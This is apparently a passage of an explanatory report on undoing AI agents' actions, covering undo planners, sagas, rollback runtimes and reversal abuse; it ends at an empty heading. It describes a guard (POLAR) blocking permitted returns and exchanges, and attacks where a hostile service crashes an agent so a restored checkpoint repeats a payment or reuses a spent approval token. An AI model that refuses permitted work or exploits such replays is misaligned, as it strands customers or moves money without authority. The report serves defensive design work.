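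4. If the administrator decides to keep the changes instead, the wrapper carries out the real deletions.

Suppose an administrator terminates a running machine that has a fixed internet address. The planner's undo is to undelete the machine, start it and reattach the address. A table that paired each call with a single inverse would probably leave out the last step.

Running the inverse calls in reverse order doesn't always work on AWS either. When an administrator changes a rule that controls how many machines run, AWS may launch more of them. Terminating the extra machines doesn't help while the new rule is in force, because AWS replaces them. A planner can avoid this if its model includes the rule. The planner also prepares a backup plan where it can, in case a step fails.

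*Supporting Undoability in System Operations* (Weber, Wada and colleagues, 2013) reports that the longest plan needed in practice had 20 steps, and that a 10-step plan took about 145 seconds to carry out. A wait of two or three minutes is usually acceptable when undoing an agent's mistake.

No sequence of calls could reverse a deletion, such as AWS destroying a disk, which is why the wrapper postpones the real deletion. Many other operations were only partly reversible, because a replacement machine gets a new identifier and creation time. The patent *Checking Undoability of an API-Controlled Computing System* (Wada and Weber, 2016) gives the example of a terminated machine whose public web name another customer has since taken. The owner can launch an identical machine but can't get the name back.

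Whether these differences matter depends on the user. An administrator who resizes a website's servers probably doesn't care when AWS created them, but may well care about their addresses. Weber and colleagues therefore built a checker that takes the user's list of properties an undo must restore, and tests whether the planner can find a way to restore them after each operation. Checking 35 operations meant solving 1,330 planning problems, which took 11 seconds. The checker can also examine a single call just before it runs, using the actual state of the account. This adds time to every call, but avoids rejecting an operation because of a situation that will never occur. According to the patent, the system can then block a call that has no undo or replace it with an equivalent one that does.

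A positive result from the checker doesn't guarantee that an operation can be undone, because the checker skips some states to save time and the operation may have no undo in one of them. Weber and colleagues had called such a result a formal guarantee, and Daum and colleagues, a group that included Weber, later corrected the claim. The checker also wrongly rejected some operations because of states that can't arise, until someone added the missing preconditions by hand. It then classified all 35 operations correctly and found only one that could not be undone, the creation of a group of machines that grows and shrinks automatically. The other 34 presumably include deletions only because the wrapper postpones them. Daum and colleagues' method gives a sound answer and finds the missing preconditions itself, in little more time.

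Even a sound answer from the planner covers only what the model represents. The AWS model recorded that a disk existed and which machine it belonged to, but nothing about the data on it. If an agent overwrote customer records on that disk, the modeled state would still match the checkpoint and the planner would find nothing to undo. Someone also has to write the model and revise it whenever the provider changes its API.

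### POLAR

Kang and colleagues' POLAR looks for a way back before the agent acts, and blocks the call if it can't find a good enough one. It relies on an ontology, a structured description in which a person has recorded how the effects of each tool can be reversed. It combines this with the current contents of the database to assemble a sequence of reversing calls, and gives each step a score:

| Relation in the ontology | Score |
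|---|---|
| Another tool is the exact inverse | *w* |
| The action is reversible while a stated condition holds | *w* if the condition holds now, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates, with some loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| The action uses something up for good | 0 |
| The action has an effect outside the system | 0 |

The weight *w*, at most 1, is the ontology author's confidence in the entry. The loss represents what the compensation leaves behind, such as a cancellation fee. For example, a compensation with a weight of 0.9 and a loss of 0.1 scores 0.81. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step, and POLAR blocks the call if that score is below 0.80 or if there is no complete sequence. POLAR ignores entries drafted by a language model until someone has approved them.

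Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on τ²-bench's simulated airline, shop and telecom company, with six models and 150 attempted runs for each combination. The table gives the average task score, from 0 to 1, without POLAR and then with it.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.35 to 0.46 | 0.21 to 0.11 | 0.03 to 0.07 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 to 0.47 | 0.05 to 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.06 |
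| Nemotron 9B | 0.28 to 0.39 | 0.17 to 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.08 |
| Gemini Flash-Lite | 0.37 to 0.48 | 0.10 to 0.08 | 0.01 to 0.01 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 0.53 to 0.45 | 0.46 to 0.21 | 0.09 to 0.11 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 to 0.54 | 0.38 to 0.17 | 0.33 to 0.27 |

POLAR improved the score in eight of the 18 combinations. On the airline tasks, it helped the four weaker models and hurt the two stronger ones. Qwen3-8B's airline gain was 0.119 in matched runs (95% confidence interval 0.057 to 0.184), so it is unlikely to be chance.

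However, the gain may have little to do with finding reversals. In a separate test with the same model, Kang and colleagues had POLAR accept only exact inverses. The airline's ontology contains none, so POLAR blocked almost every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, apparently because a weak agent that often makes wrong changes does better when it can make almost none.

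In the shop, POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered orders, which customers are allowed to request. With gpt-oss-120B, it blocked 150 attempted returns and 103 exchanges, and the average score fell by more than half. A return reverses a purchase. If a program requires every call to be reversible, it will also block refunds and cancellations, which may leave an agent unable to correct its mistakes. A better rule would compare the risk of the reversal with the harm of leaving the original action in place.

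The task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented, and nobody checked whether the blocked calls were harmful. POLAR also never runs the sequences it finds, so a mistake in the ontology could let through a call that has no working undo.

### Who should vouch for a declaration, and how to test it

A false claim that a call is reversible can do more damage than no claim, because a client may skip the confirmation that would have caught a mistake. A client can safely accept any server's declaration that its own tool is irreversible, since the worst result is an unnecessary request for confirmation. It should accept a claim of reversibility only from a source it has reason to trust.

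The provider is usually the best party to say whether a call can be reversed, because it controls the stored data and the reversing call. An outside developer who wraps the provider's API in an MCP server may not know how long the provider keeps deleted files, or hear when that period changes. But even the provider can't always make a blanket promise. Whether AWS can restore a deleted disk, for example, depends on the customer's settings. In such cases the provider should say whether the call can be reversed for the particular object and account, shortly before the call is made.

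The Model Context Protocol project distinguishes hints, which are useful even if some servers get them wrong, from contracts, which have to be true. A claim that lets an agent act without asking is a contract. The project recommends enforcing contracts outside the hints, for example in the software that checks permissions. Google does this by requiring a separate permission to expunge deleted items.

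Testing would catch many false declarations. *Revoco*, an open-source tool, plans an undo before each action and regularly tests every inverse on a canary, a disposable object whose state it compares before and after. A reversal endpoint that nobody has called is unproven, like a backup that nobody has restored ("a hypothesis", in Revoco's description).

Such a test should cover more than whether the call succeeds. Besides their three conditions for exact restoration, Waghmare and Sufi expect a defensible claim to include a verified recovery and protection for later work. A provider could turn most of these conditions into an automatic test for each pair of calls:

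1. Create a disposable object in a test account and record its state.
2. Run the action and then the declared reversal, using a token with only the permissions an agent would have.
3. Compare the two states, ignoring only the differences that the declaration lists as residue.
4. Repeat the test with an edit by another user between the action and the reversal, and check that the edit survives.
5. Repeat it just before and just after the stated deadline.

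The second step would have shown that Railway's API lets an agent delete a volume but not restore it. The test should run again whenever the provider changes either call, because the change may make the declaration false.

A canary can't reveal every limit on reversal. A test payment never reaches a real bank, so it won't show that a customer's account has closed. A disposable file has no readers, so even restoring it perfectly won't show whether someone has already copied a real file. The provider has to declare these limits, and clients have to trust what it declares.

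## How is a chain of actions across several services undone?

An agent that books a trip may call an airline, a hotel and a car rental company. If the car booking fails, the questions are whether to cancel the flight and the hotel, in which order, and what to do if a cancellation fails. These questions remain even if every booking has a reliable cancellation call. Database researchers published the standard method in 1987, but they designed it for programs whose steps a programmer wrote in advance, whereas an agent chooses its steps as it works.

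### Why one transaction cannot cover several companies

If the flight, hotel and car bookings were all stored in one database, a program could make them in a single transaction. If the car booking failed, the database would undo the other two before anyone saw them.

Databases on separate machines can do the same through two-phase commit. A coordinator has each database prepare its change and guarantee that it can complete it. If they all do, the coordinator instructs them to go ahead. Otherwise, it instructs them all to drop the change. Each database has to lock the affected data from the time it gives its guarantee until it receives the final instruction. If the coordinator crashes during that time, the data may stay locked until it recovers. According to Reactive Design Patterns' *Saga*, part of a guide to software design, a shared lock takes a lot of resources to obtain and can be impossible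 to get when the network between the participants breaks.

A company may accept these risks among its own machines, but an airline is unlikely to let a stranger's agent lock its seats. Most APIs also have no endpoint for preparing a change, and Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Atomix* that software on the agent's side can't make up for this. Try-confirm-cancel is the closest alternative, but it works only if every provider in the chain offers reservations.

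### Sagas

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposes a way to speed up databases in which long transactions hold data that shorter ones need. It splits a long transaction into a sequence of smaller ones, called a saga. Each smaller transaction commits as soon as it finishes and then releases its data.

Every step *T*ᵢ in a saga has a compensation *C*ᵢ. If all goes well, the database runs

*T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₙ

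If the step after *T*ⱼ fails, the database compensates for the completed steps in reverse:

*T*₁, …, *T*ⱼ, *C*ⱼ, …, *C*₁

The database guarantees that one of these two things happens. Either every step succeeds, or compensations run to repair what the completed steps did.

*Fault Tolerance and Data Consistency Using Distributed Sagas* applies the idea to a trip whose bookings sit in several services' databases. The guarantee is weaker in this case because nobody controls all the databases. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (2026) describes a compensation as a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. For example, an agent's token may let it book a hotel room but not cancel the booking.

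The agent may also have to reverse the step that failed. The sequence above doesn't compensate for that step because a failed database transaction leaves no changes, but a failed API call may have taken effect without the agent finding out.

A saga also gives up isolation, the property that keeps a transaction's unfinished changes hidden from everyone else. Suppose the agent books a hotel's last room and cancels ten minutes later. Another traveler who looked during those ten minutes saw a full hotel and may have booked elsewhere, in which case the cancellation doesn't recover the booking the hotel lost.

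### A trip without a car

Suppose the agent books a $500 flight, which the customer can cancel for free within 24 hours, and then a $300 hotel room, which costs $40 to cancel. The agent then tries to rent a car, but the rental company has none left.

| Time | Call | Result | What the customer has | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | Book the flight | Success | A flight | $500 |
| 10:01 | Book the hotel | Success | A flight and a room | $800 |
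| 10:02 | Book the car | No cars available | A flight and a room | $800 |
| 10:03 | Cancel the hotel | Success, with a $40 fee | A flight | $540 |
| 10:04 | Cancel the flight | Full refund | Nothing | $40 |

The agent cancels in reverse order because later steps may depend on earlier ones. If the hotel gave the airline's passengers a discount, cancelling the flight first could change the terms of the hotel booking. If the bookings are independent, the agent can cancel them in any order, and it makes sense to start with the one whose free cancellation ends soonest.

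The customer may not want to cancel the trip. A taxi from the airport might do as well as a rental car, so the agent should look for an alternative, or ask the customer, before cancelling.

Once the agent has bought a non-refundable plane ticket, it can't fully undo the trip. If the car booking then fails, the agent can only try other car companies or leave the customer to travel without a car. It is safer to book the refundable hotel and car first and buy the ticket once both have succeeded. If the flight sells out in the meantime, the customer loses only the $40 hotel fee. Steps the agent can repeat until they work, such as sending the customer the itinerary, come last.

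When a trip requires two non-refundable purchases, such as a flight and a concert ticket, no buying order is completely safe, because the second item may be unavailable after the agent has bought the first.

### When a cancellation fails

Suppose the hotel's system doesn't respond at 10:03. The agent can repeat the cancellation with the same idempotency key. If the hotel stays unreachable and the bookings are unrelated, the agent should go on to cancel the flight, because the flight's free cancellation period is running out. If the second booking depended on the first, cancelling the first might make matters worse, so a person should review it.

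Long chains fail surprisingly often even when each reversal is reliable. If five independent cancellations each succeed 98% of the time, the chance that all five succeed is

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.904

About one rollback in ten would therefore leave at least one booking in place. With ten cancellations, it would be almost one in five.

Retrying helps a great deal with temporary faults. If a second attempt also has a 98% chance of success, whatever went wrong the first time, all five cancellations succeed 99.8% of the time. But retrying doesn't help when a deadline has passed or the agent lacks permission. In practice, failures also tend to happen at the same time. An outage at the agent's own company could block every cancellation and leave the customer with the whole trip still booked.

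A system that undoes chains of actions therefore has to report what it could not undo. Mohammadi and colleagues' system, also called Atomix, marks an effect as "unresolved" if its compensation failed, left a cost or never existed, and reports it to the person operating the agent, who can then phone the hotel.

### Undoing steps that nobody planned

A programmer who writes a travel website knows that it books a flight, a hotel and a car, and can write the three cancellations along with the bookings. An agent asked to arrange the same trip might find a package deal, split the journey over two airlines or book a train. The programmer would have to prepare for every path the agent could take.

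Undo is still uncommon in work on agents. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep memory and state over time, found that only 27 of the 435 works it examined offer any way to roll back.

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) was an early proposal to build undo into the runtime, the software that carries out an agent's calls. The paper argued that people can judge an action's result more easily than they can check the code beforehand, as long as they can then reverse the action or limit the damage.

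GoEX pairs each action with an undo action. It looks for the pair in a table of known ones, and if it finds none, it has a language model write the reversing call and records whether that call worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may get each new reversal wrong once, which is a serious error if the first attempt involves a real payment. A developer who wants more certainty can fill in the table and restrict the agent to the actions in it. For actions that have no undo, such as sending e-mail, GoEX limits the damage by controlling which credentials the agent can use. The paper reports no tests of how often the undo actions worked.

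Patil and colleagues also suggested attaching a transaction ID to an agent's calls. A provider could then find everything the agent had done for one task and possibly roll it back. Each provider would still have to reverse its own part, but the agent wouldn't need to list every call.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) deals with unknown steps by having a language model plan the task before it starts. In the paper's example, a customer wants to travel from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne and back for at most $5,000. The system proposes itineraries and, once the customer chooses one, turns the five necessary bookings into a saga. If a booking fails, SagaLLM runs the cancellations and replans the affected part of the trip. It also stores confirmation numbers and cancellation deadlines outside the model's working memory, because a model may lose these details in a long conversation.

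Many of Chang and Geng's tests were of planning rather than cancelling. In one, a relative's flight to a Thanksgiving dinner in Boston would land three hours late. Claude 3.7's revised schedule left a turkey unattended in the oven and moved dinner from 6:00 to 6:30, both against the instructions. SagaLLM gives such constraints to separate agents that check the plan. These checks may well prevent mistakes, but such tests don't show whether a chain of real bookings could be fully reversed.

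### How Robust Agent Compensation works

*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, from researchers at the software company WSO2 and the University of Stuttgart, presents a system that needs no plan. RAC records the agent's actions and uses the record to undo them in reverse order.

1. Before each tool call, RAC adds an entry to a permanent log and marks it as pending. When the call returns, RAC stores the result and marks the entry as completed or failed.
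2. If a call fails for a reason that looks temporary, RAC waits and tries again. If that doesn't work, it asks a language model for another tool that could do the same job.
3. If both attempts fail, RAC reads the log, works out which actions depended on others, and sorts them so that it undoes the dependent ones first.
4. It finds and runs a compensating tool for each action, using the logged inputs and results.
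5. It adds a summary of the failure and the rollback to the agent's context, and the agent decides what to do next.

In the trip without a car, the log would contain the booking references the agent needs to cancel the hotel and the flight. The agent doesn't have to remember them or work out the order in which to cancel the bookings.

RAC rolls back everything it has logged and cannot keep the flight while cancelling the hotel. If a compensation fails, the published algorithm returns an error for the user instead of undoing the remaining actions. In the example, if the hotel refused to cancel, RAC would never ask the airline to cancel the flight. The algorithm also appears to undo only actions that the log lists as completed, so a booking whose acknowledgement was lost could remain in place after the rollback.

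To find a compensating tool, RAC checks the developer's settings in the agent framework and the descriptions of the MCP tools. It uses a language model only if neither identifies one. The paper is inconsistent about whether the settings or the descriptions are checked first. Checking the settings first seems better, because the developer can then override an incorrect description.

The declaration in MCP is an annotation called "x-compensation-tool". Its value is the name of another tool on the same server, so for "book_flight" it could be "cancel_flight". This is easy for a provider to add, but it doesn't include the deadline or the cost. If nobody has specified which values to pass between the two tools, RAC has a language model match them. The model could match them incorrectly, in which case the agent could call the right cancellation tool but cancel the wrong booking.

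RAC treats a tool without a known compensation as free of side effects because many harmless tools, such as one that prints text, have no opposite, and raising an error for each of them would interrupt normal work. Its developers suggest that a future version could ask the user or a language model. A simpler improvement would be to list every call to such a tool in the rollback report unless the provider has marked the tool as read-only. The agent could keep working, and the user would still learn about actions that had not been undone, such as sending an e-mail.

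### The group-booking test

RAC's developers compared it with SagaLLM, with a plain agent built in the LangGraph framework, and with the same agent given instructions for recovering from failures. SagaLLM's published code failed when they ran it. They wrote to its authors, got no reply, and repaired the code themselves, filling in part of the procedure. The results may therefore understate what SagaLLM's authors could have achieved with it.

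On the customer service tasks of τ²-bench, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases, but these tasks also count as successful if the agent correctly leaves a problem to a person. In the telecom tasks, RAC solved the customer's problem 99% of the time and SagaLLM 2%. On five planning problems from the REALM-Bench benchmark, RAC used between 9,000 and 33,000 tokens, the pieces of text that models process, while SagaLLM used between 52,000 and 250,000.

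The more relevant tests had failures that the instructions didn't mention. In two, the agent scheduled jobs on machines that broke down, either temporarily or for good. In the third, it booked unrelated flights for three people, one after another, and the last booking always failed, so the agent had to cancel the first two. The table shows how many of three attempts succeeded.

| Test | Model | Plain agent | Agent told how to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
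|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdowns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Temporary breakdowns | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Group booking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Group booking | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RAC did best overall, but with GPT-5.4, the stronger model, every system failed all three attempts at the group booking, which is the test that most resembles undoing a real chain. The developers blame hallucinations. Three attempts are too few to tell whether GPT-5.4 is really worse at this, but they do show that a log and a rollback algorithm don't make recovery reliable by themselves. In these tests, RAC normally relied on a language model to find the compensating tools and their inputs. A version with tool pairs that the developers had entered by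 hand did just as well on seven other problems, but the published group booking results don't include it.

An agent that can start again after a rollback needs a limit on how often it books and cancels. With the weaker model, RAC recorded 15 compensations in the group booking, apparently an average per attempt, when two cancellations would have been enough. SagaLLM did far worse in the test with permanent breakdowns when the developers removed its limits. It replanned ten times, made about 34,000 unnecessary compensations and used five million tokens before it stopped. An airline would probably have blocked a customer long before that point.

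### Holding effects back until the task is finished

A runtime can hold back a chain's effects until the whole task has passed a check, instead of undoing them after a failure. Drafts and reservations do this for one action at a time, and Cordon and Atomix do it for a whole chain.

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats a task as a single transaction. The agent's file changes go into a shadow copy of its workspace, where the agent can read them as if they were real. Messages and calls to outside services wait in an outbox. When the task is ready, Cordon checks all of it together, then either applies the file changes and sends what is in the outbox, or discards both.

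Checking the whole task can reveal a problem that checking each step separately would miss. In one example, an agent investigates an outage by reading logs that contain a secret key, summarizes them and prepares a message to a team channel. The agent needs to read the logs and tell the team, but the message may contain information that came from the key. Cordon records which earlier results the agent used to produce each new one, so it can trace the message back to the key before the message is sent.

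Chen and colleagues tested 45 tasks in which the agent would break a rule, for instance by leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the harmful effect occurred in all 45. Defenses modeled on existing products, such as sandboxes and output filters, stopped 14, detected 5 too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. On two ordinary benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

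The tasks covered five kinds of risk that closely match Cordon's rules, so the perfect score is less impressive than it looks. A rule against leaking keys won't catch an agent that books a hotel in the wrong city. Rolling back by discarding the shadow copy took about four milliseconds, and the agent could continue afterwards in all 15 trials. With Git's reset command, it could continue in only 12 of 15, even when a second command removed leftover files. But these trials involved only local files, where the runtime controls everything it has to restore. Once Cordon releases a message, it can only keep a record that somebody can use to compensate for it later.

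*Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, 2026) applies a similar approach to agents that analyze data. Each round of work is accepted only after it passes a check. The approach suits data analysis because a rejected analysis has usually changed nothing outside the agent's workspace.

A trip is harder to hold back, because the agent needs real answers along the way. It can't choose a hotel near the right airport until an airline has confirmed the flight. Atomix therefore treats effects differently according to whether anyone can reverse them:

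| Kind of effect | While the task runs | If the task succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, such as a refundable booking | The call runs at once | The booking stands | Atomix cancels it |
| Easy to delay, such as writing a local file | Atomix holds the change | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Irreversible, such as an e-mail | Atomix holds the call | Atomix sends it | Atomix discards it |

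In the trip example, the agent would receive real confirmations for the flight and the hotel. Atomix would hold the e-mail announcing the trip to the customer's colleagues, then discard it when the car booking failed. Until then, the agent would get only a note that the message is queued. That is enough for an e-mail, but not for a bank transfer when the next service needs the receipt.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested holding back e-mails in 500 tasks that should have ended without a message. An ordinary saga sent 400 e-mails anyway, while Atomix sent none. Atomix also delivered all 500 e-mails in a matching set of valid tasks. A saga with the e-mail as its last step would probably have sent far fewer unwanted messages, so part of the difference comes from the order of the steps. Two older methods also sent no unwanted e-mails, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for the e-mail tool, compared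 with 17 for Atomix.

The method works only if someone has classified each tool correctly. When the experimenters mislabeled the e-mail tool, 300 of the 500 unwanted messages went out. Atomix thus depends on the same kind of declaration as RAC, though it reports a missing compensation instead of treating the action as having nothing to undo.

In a test of recovery on simulated shop tasks, faults affected 30% of an agent's calls. Atomix finished 17 of 30 tasks without leaving anything behind, while sagas and several other methods finished at most two. Restoring a checkpoint and replaying the task succeeded in 16 of 30, so Atomix had no real advantage over that method in this test. Atomix did have an advantage with e-mail, where replaying had sent 200 of the 500 unwanted messages.

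Undoing one agent's chain may also disturb another agent's chain when both work on the same order, for example if one cancels the order while the other changes its address. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) lists this among the open problems of rollback. Atomix reduces the problem by making a transaction final only when no earlier work on the same object can still arrive, and by starting again if something the agent read has changed. With four agents competing for the same order, Atomix allowed no conflicts, compared with about five per run when each call was locked separately. Locking the order for the whole task also prevented conflicts, but made the agents wait.

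When a task ends with two irreversible effects, such as a bank transfer and an e-mail, Atomix has to release one before the other. The second may then keep failing after the first has taken effect. Mohammadi and colleagues concede that no runtime can prevent this, because preventing it would require the bank and the mail server to commit together. Atomix retries a limited number of times, then stops and records which effects went through.

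Both systems are prototypes. Atomix runs as a single process and doesn't yet work across several machines. *Janus* (2026), which describes a related system, notes that the crash tests have been limited. Atomix's tests ran within one process, and Cordon's consisted of a rollback and a check that the agent could resume.

### What workflow software supplies

Companies already use workflow software to run long sequences of steps and resume them after a crash. Cloudflare added rollbacks to its Workflows product in 2026. In *How we built saga rollbacks for Cloudflare Workflows*, Kavitha, Malden and Venceslau explain rollbacks with a transfer between two banks. The program debits an account at Bank A, credits an account at Bank B and e-mails both owners. If the credit at Bank B fails, the program has to return the money to the account at Bank A.

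In a Cloudflare workflow, a developer attaches a rollback function to each step. Cloudflare records which steps started, which finished and what they returned. If the whole workflow fails, Cloudflare runs the rollback functions in the reverse of the order the steps started, with retries and time limits. If the program handles an error itself, nothing is rolled back.

The record survives a crash of Cloudflare's own software, but the rollback functions may not. Cloudflare recovers them by rerunning the program, using the stored results instead of repeating the completed steps. For an agent, the stored results would have to include the model's decisions. Otherwise the model might choose a different hotel the second time, and the program would no longer match the record.

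Cloudflare also runs the rollback function for the step that failed, since a payment may have gone through before the error. The function receives the step's result, or nothing if the step failed before returning one. The developer has to decide what to do when there is no result, and Cloudflare's example shows how hard this is.

In the example, the rollback for Bank B does nothing if it has no result. If Bank B credited the account but its reply got lost, the program leaves that money in place and also refunds the account at Bank A, so the customers end up with the amount twice. The rollback for Bank A doesn't check for a result. If Bank A refused the original debit because the account was empty, the program would still try to credit the account with money that had never left it.

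Workflow software can't solve this alone, because only the banks know what happened. Each bank has to offer a reversal call, preferably one that accepts the original request's idempotency key, as PayPal's cancellation endpoint does. Cloudflare controls when the refund runs, but the developer has to write it and the bank has to accept it.

If a rollback function keeps failing, Cloudflare records the failure and skips the remaining rollback functions. In their version of the same program without the new feature, Kavitha and colleagues include a code comment telling developers to keep going when one reversal fails. Continuing is better for independent bookings, but to make Cloudflare do so, a developer has to catch the error inside the rollback function and report it separately.

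### When another company's agent takes over

A chain can also come to depend on an agent that the first agent doesn't control. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes an assistant that pays a deposit to reserve an apartment and then sends the tenant's documents to the letting agency's agent. That agent demands the tenant's complete bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the exchange, but the application remains unfinished and the tenant loses the deposit.

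Bhatia and Neuman object that SagaLLM's compensations are part of a plan the letting agency's agent has never seen. They propose putting the compensation in the token that authorizes the action, so that an agent given permission to reserve something also gets the instructions and permission to release it. This would fix the common problem of agents being allowed to book but not cancel. They haven't built it, and they acknowledge that it is hard to tell every agent in a long chain to stop when each can check its token without contacting a central service.

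No compensating action would recover the deposit. For such cases, Bhatia and Neuman want the system to pause before it gives up and show the tenant what it has completed, what it has undone, what is still pending and what it can't reverse. The tenant could then negotiate with the agency, send the documents after all or accept the loss. If the tenant is asleep and the reservation is about to lapse, the agent needs an earlier instruction, such as never to send biometric data, however large the deposit.

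## How can reversal be abused or cause new harm?

Undoing an action can cause harm even when the undo works as designed. If someone restores an agent to an earlier state but not the services it called, the agent may pay the same bill again. A reversal endpoint also gives its caller power over money, access and data, which a fraudster or hijacked agent can misuse.

### When the agent goes back and the world doesn't

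Many agent frameworks, the software that developers use to build and run agents, save checkpoints so that an agent can continue after a crash. The ACRFence paper (Zheng and colleagues, March 2026) describes an agent that transfers $500 to Bob and then asks a service Bob controls to confirm the receipt. The service sends a faulty reply that crashes the agent. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent no longer remembers paying and pays again. It makes up a new reference number, so the bank treats this as a separate payment and Bob gets $1,000 in total.

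In a test with a simulated bank and the open model Qwen3-32B running in Claude Code, all ten runs with a restored checkpoint produced a duplicate transfer, and none of the ten runs without one did. Users have reported related problems, mostly repeated tool calls, in all 12 frameworks surveyed.

A restored agent can also reuse an approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token. After the deletion, a dishonest employee restores the agent to its state just after the approval. The agent has the token again, and the employee tells it to delete a different customer's data. In two tests, this worked both times when the server checked only that the token was genuine, but failed when the server also kept a list of used tokens.

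As a remedy, Zheng and colleagues propose ACRFence, a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible call. After a restore, a language model compares each new call with the record, ignoring details such as reference numbers and times. If the agent is repeating a payment of the same amount to the same recipient, ACRFence returns the stored result without contacting the bank. If the recipient has changed, it blocks the new call and shows the earlier one. The new call can go ahead only as part of an explicit new branch of work. ACRFence also warns the agent before it reuses a spent token.

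The paper covers only the attacks, so the remedy is untested. The comparison could mistake an intended second payment for a repeat. The explicit branch is better at preventing accidents than fraud, since a dishonest employee could declare a branch. The server still needs its own list of used tokens.

### What survives a rollback

In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems more broadly. They ran 347 benchmark tasks in each of five frameworks, restored one randomly chosen checkpoint per run, and checked whether the agent could safely continue. A run could have several problems.

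| Problem after the restore | Example | Share of 1,735 runs |
|---|---|---|
| The checkpoint left out something the agent needs | The agent remembers checking a file, but the file has gone back to an unchecked version | 67.2% |
| Parts of the checkpoint come from different moments | The record of a passed test is newer than the restored code | 28.2% |
| The outside world has changed | A saved list of recipients includes someone who has left the company | 11.4% |
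| The agent gets a different result the second time | A random selection of tests misses a defect that the first selection caught | 67.7% |
| An outside effect remains, but the agent's record of it is gone | A new password stays active and nobody keeps track of it | 2.3% |

The two highest figures probably overstate the danger. Wu and colleagues counted a difference as relevant to security if it could change the task's outcome, and many ordinary errors can do that. The 2.3% is probably too low for agents in business, because few of the benchmark tasks changed anything in an outside service.

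In one demonstration, an agent removed malware from a program's code and scanned the clean version. A rollback then restored the malware but left the passing scan result in the agent's memory, and the agent released the infected code. A developer can prevent this by tying each scan result to the exact version scanned, so that the result becomes invalid when the files change. This requires a new scan after every rollback.

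Changing when the agent saves its progress doesn't help. In a further test, Wu and colleagues interrupted 96 workflows between an outside action, such as a payment, and the record of it. When the agent acted before saving, 90 workflows went wrong because the restored agent could repeat the action. When it saved first, 93 went wrong because the restored agent skipped an action that had never happened. Preventing both errors requires support from the service, such as an idempotency key or a lasting record of what it has done.

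In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) tested how five frameworks continue after a crash or a pause for human approval, and no two behaved alike. According to CrewAI's documentation, a restored run skips completed work, but in the test it repeated a finished step. The framework's own total was still correct, and the duplicate appeared only in Khan's separate ledger.

When a person returned to an earlier approval in LangGraph and changed the answer, the system still acted on the original answer in all 80 runs with two Claude models. In one recorded case, the approved tool ran again with the old value, so trying to correct the decision repeated the action.

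One approval could also trigger the same step several times if several processes responded to it at once. With 16 processes, LangGraph ran the approved step 16 times in each of ten repetitions, with either of two databases. Khan's repair has each process claim the approval in the shared database before starting the step. In a test with two machines, the step ran once in each of ten repetitions with the repair and twice in each of ten without it.

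Khan also proves that no framework can always handle a second answer correctly unless the message is marked as either a repeated delivery or a deliberate new branch. This is a good argument for the explicit branch in ACRFence, and for including the same kind of marker in any call that resumes an agent.

### Refunds to the wrong person, or for the wrong reason

A refund endpoint pays out money, so people have a reason to trick an agent into calling it. The most dangerous refunds are unreferenced ones, which aren't tied to an earlier payment. According to Adyen, a shop can use them to return any amount to any card presented at the terminal. Oracle's *Unreferenced Refunds* advises merchants to restrict them to staff such as managers and finance administrators, and to compare refunds with sales afterwards. Agents have little need for unreferenced refunds and should be limited to refunding the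 original payment method, even though a person then has to step in when the customer's account has closed.

This rule doesn't stop customers who lie, because they are the original payers. Visa's *2026 Global eCommerce Payments & Fraud Report* (2026) lists refund and policy abuse first among the five most common kinds of fraud, each of which affected at least a third of the merchants surveyed. Payments Industry Intelligence's *E-commerce payments enter the age of managed complexity* reports that 61% of merchants in the same survey saw such abuse increase, and that the most common form was a false claim that goods had not arrived. The National Retail Federation and Happy Returns' *2025 Retail Returns Landscape* (2025) puts the fraudulent share of returns at 9%, based on estimates by retailers that track it.

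Visa and Happy Returns both sell services to merchants with this problem, and the figures cover all refunds, not only those issued by agents. Agents could make the problem worse because a story that persuades one copy of an agent will probably persuade the others. Fraudsters already share methods, and the National Retail Federation's *NRF PROTECT* (2026) cites Happy Returns data in which organized networks accounted for nearly one in five fraudulent orders.

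A merchant can reduce losses from bad refunds by capping what an agent refunds per customer and per day, and by requiring evidence, such as a parcel scan, for refunds above a certain amount. Adyen's *Refunds* describes a pilot for online marketplaces that checks each refund against the seller's balance instead of the marketplace's funds. The pilot allows a small overdraft, so a run of bad refunds stops soon after the seller's money runs out.

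Safeguards against abuse also hurt honest customers. If a concert is cancelled, thousands of customers are owed refunds on the same day, and a daily cap would delay most of those refunds. Fraud checks can flag legitimate orders. In Visa's survey, 65% of merchants estimated that they wrongly treated 2% to 10% of online orders as fraudulent.

Charging for returns looks even less promising. About 57% of shoppers told the National Retail Federation and Happy Returns that they had stopped buying from a retailer after it began charging. Among merchants who described the effects of these fees, 42% reported less return fraud and 44% reported more.

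### Cancellations as a weapon

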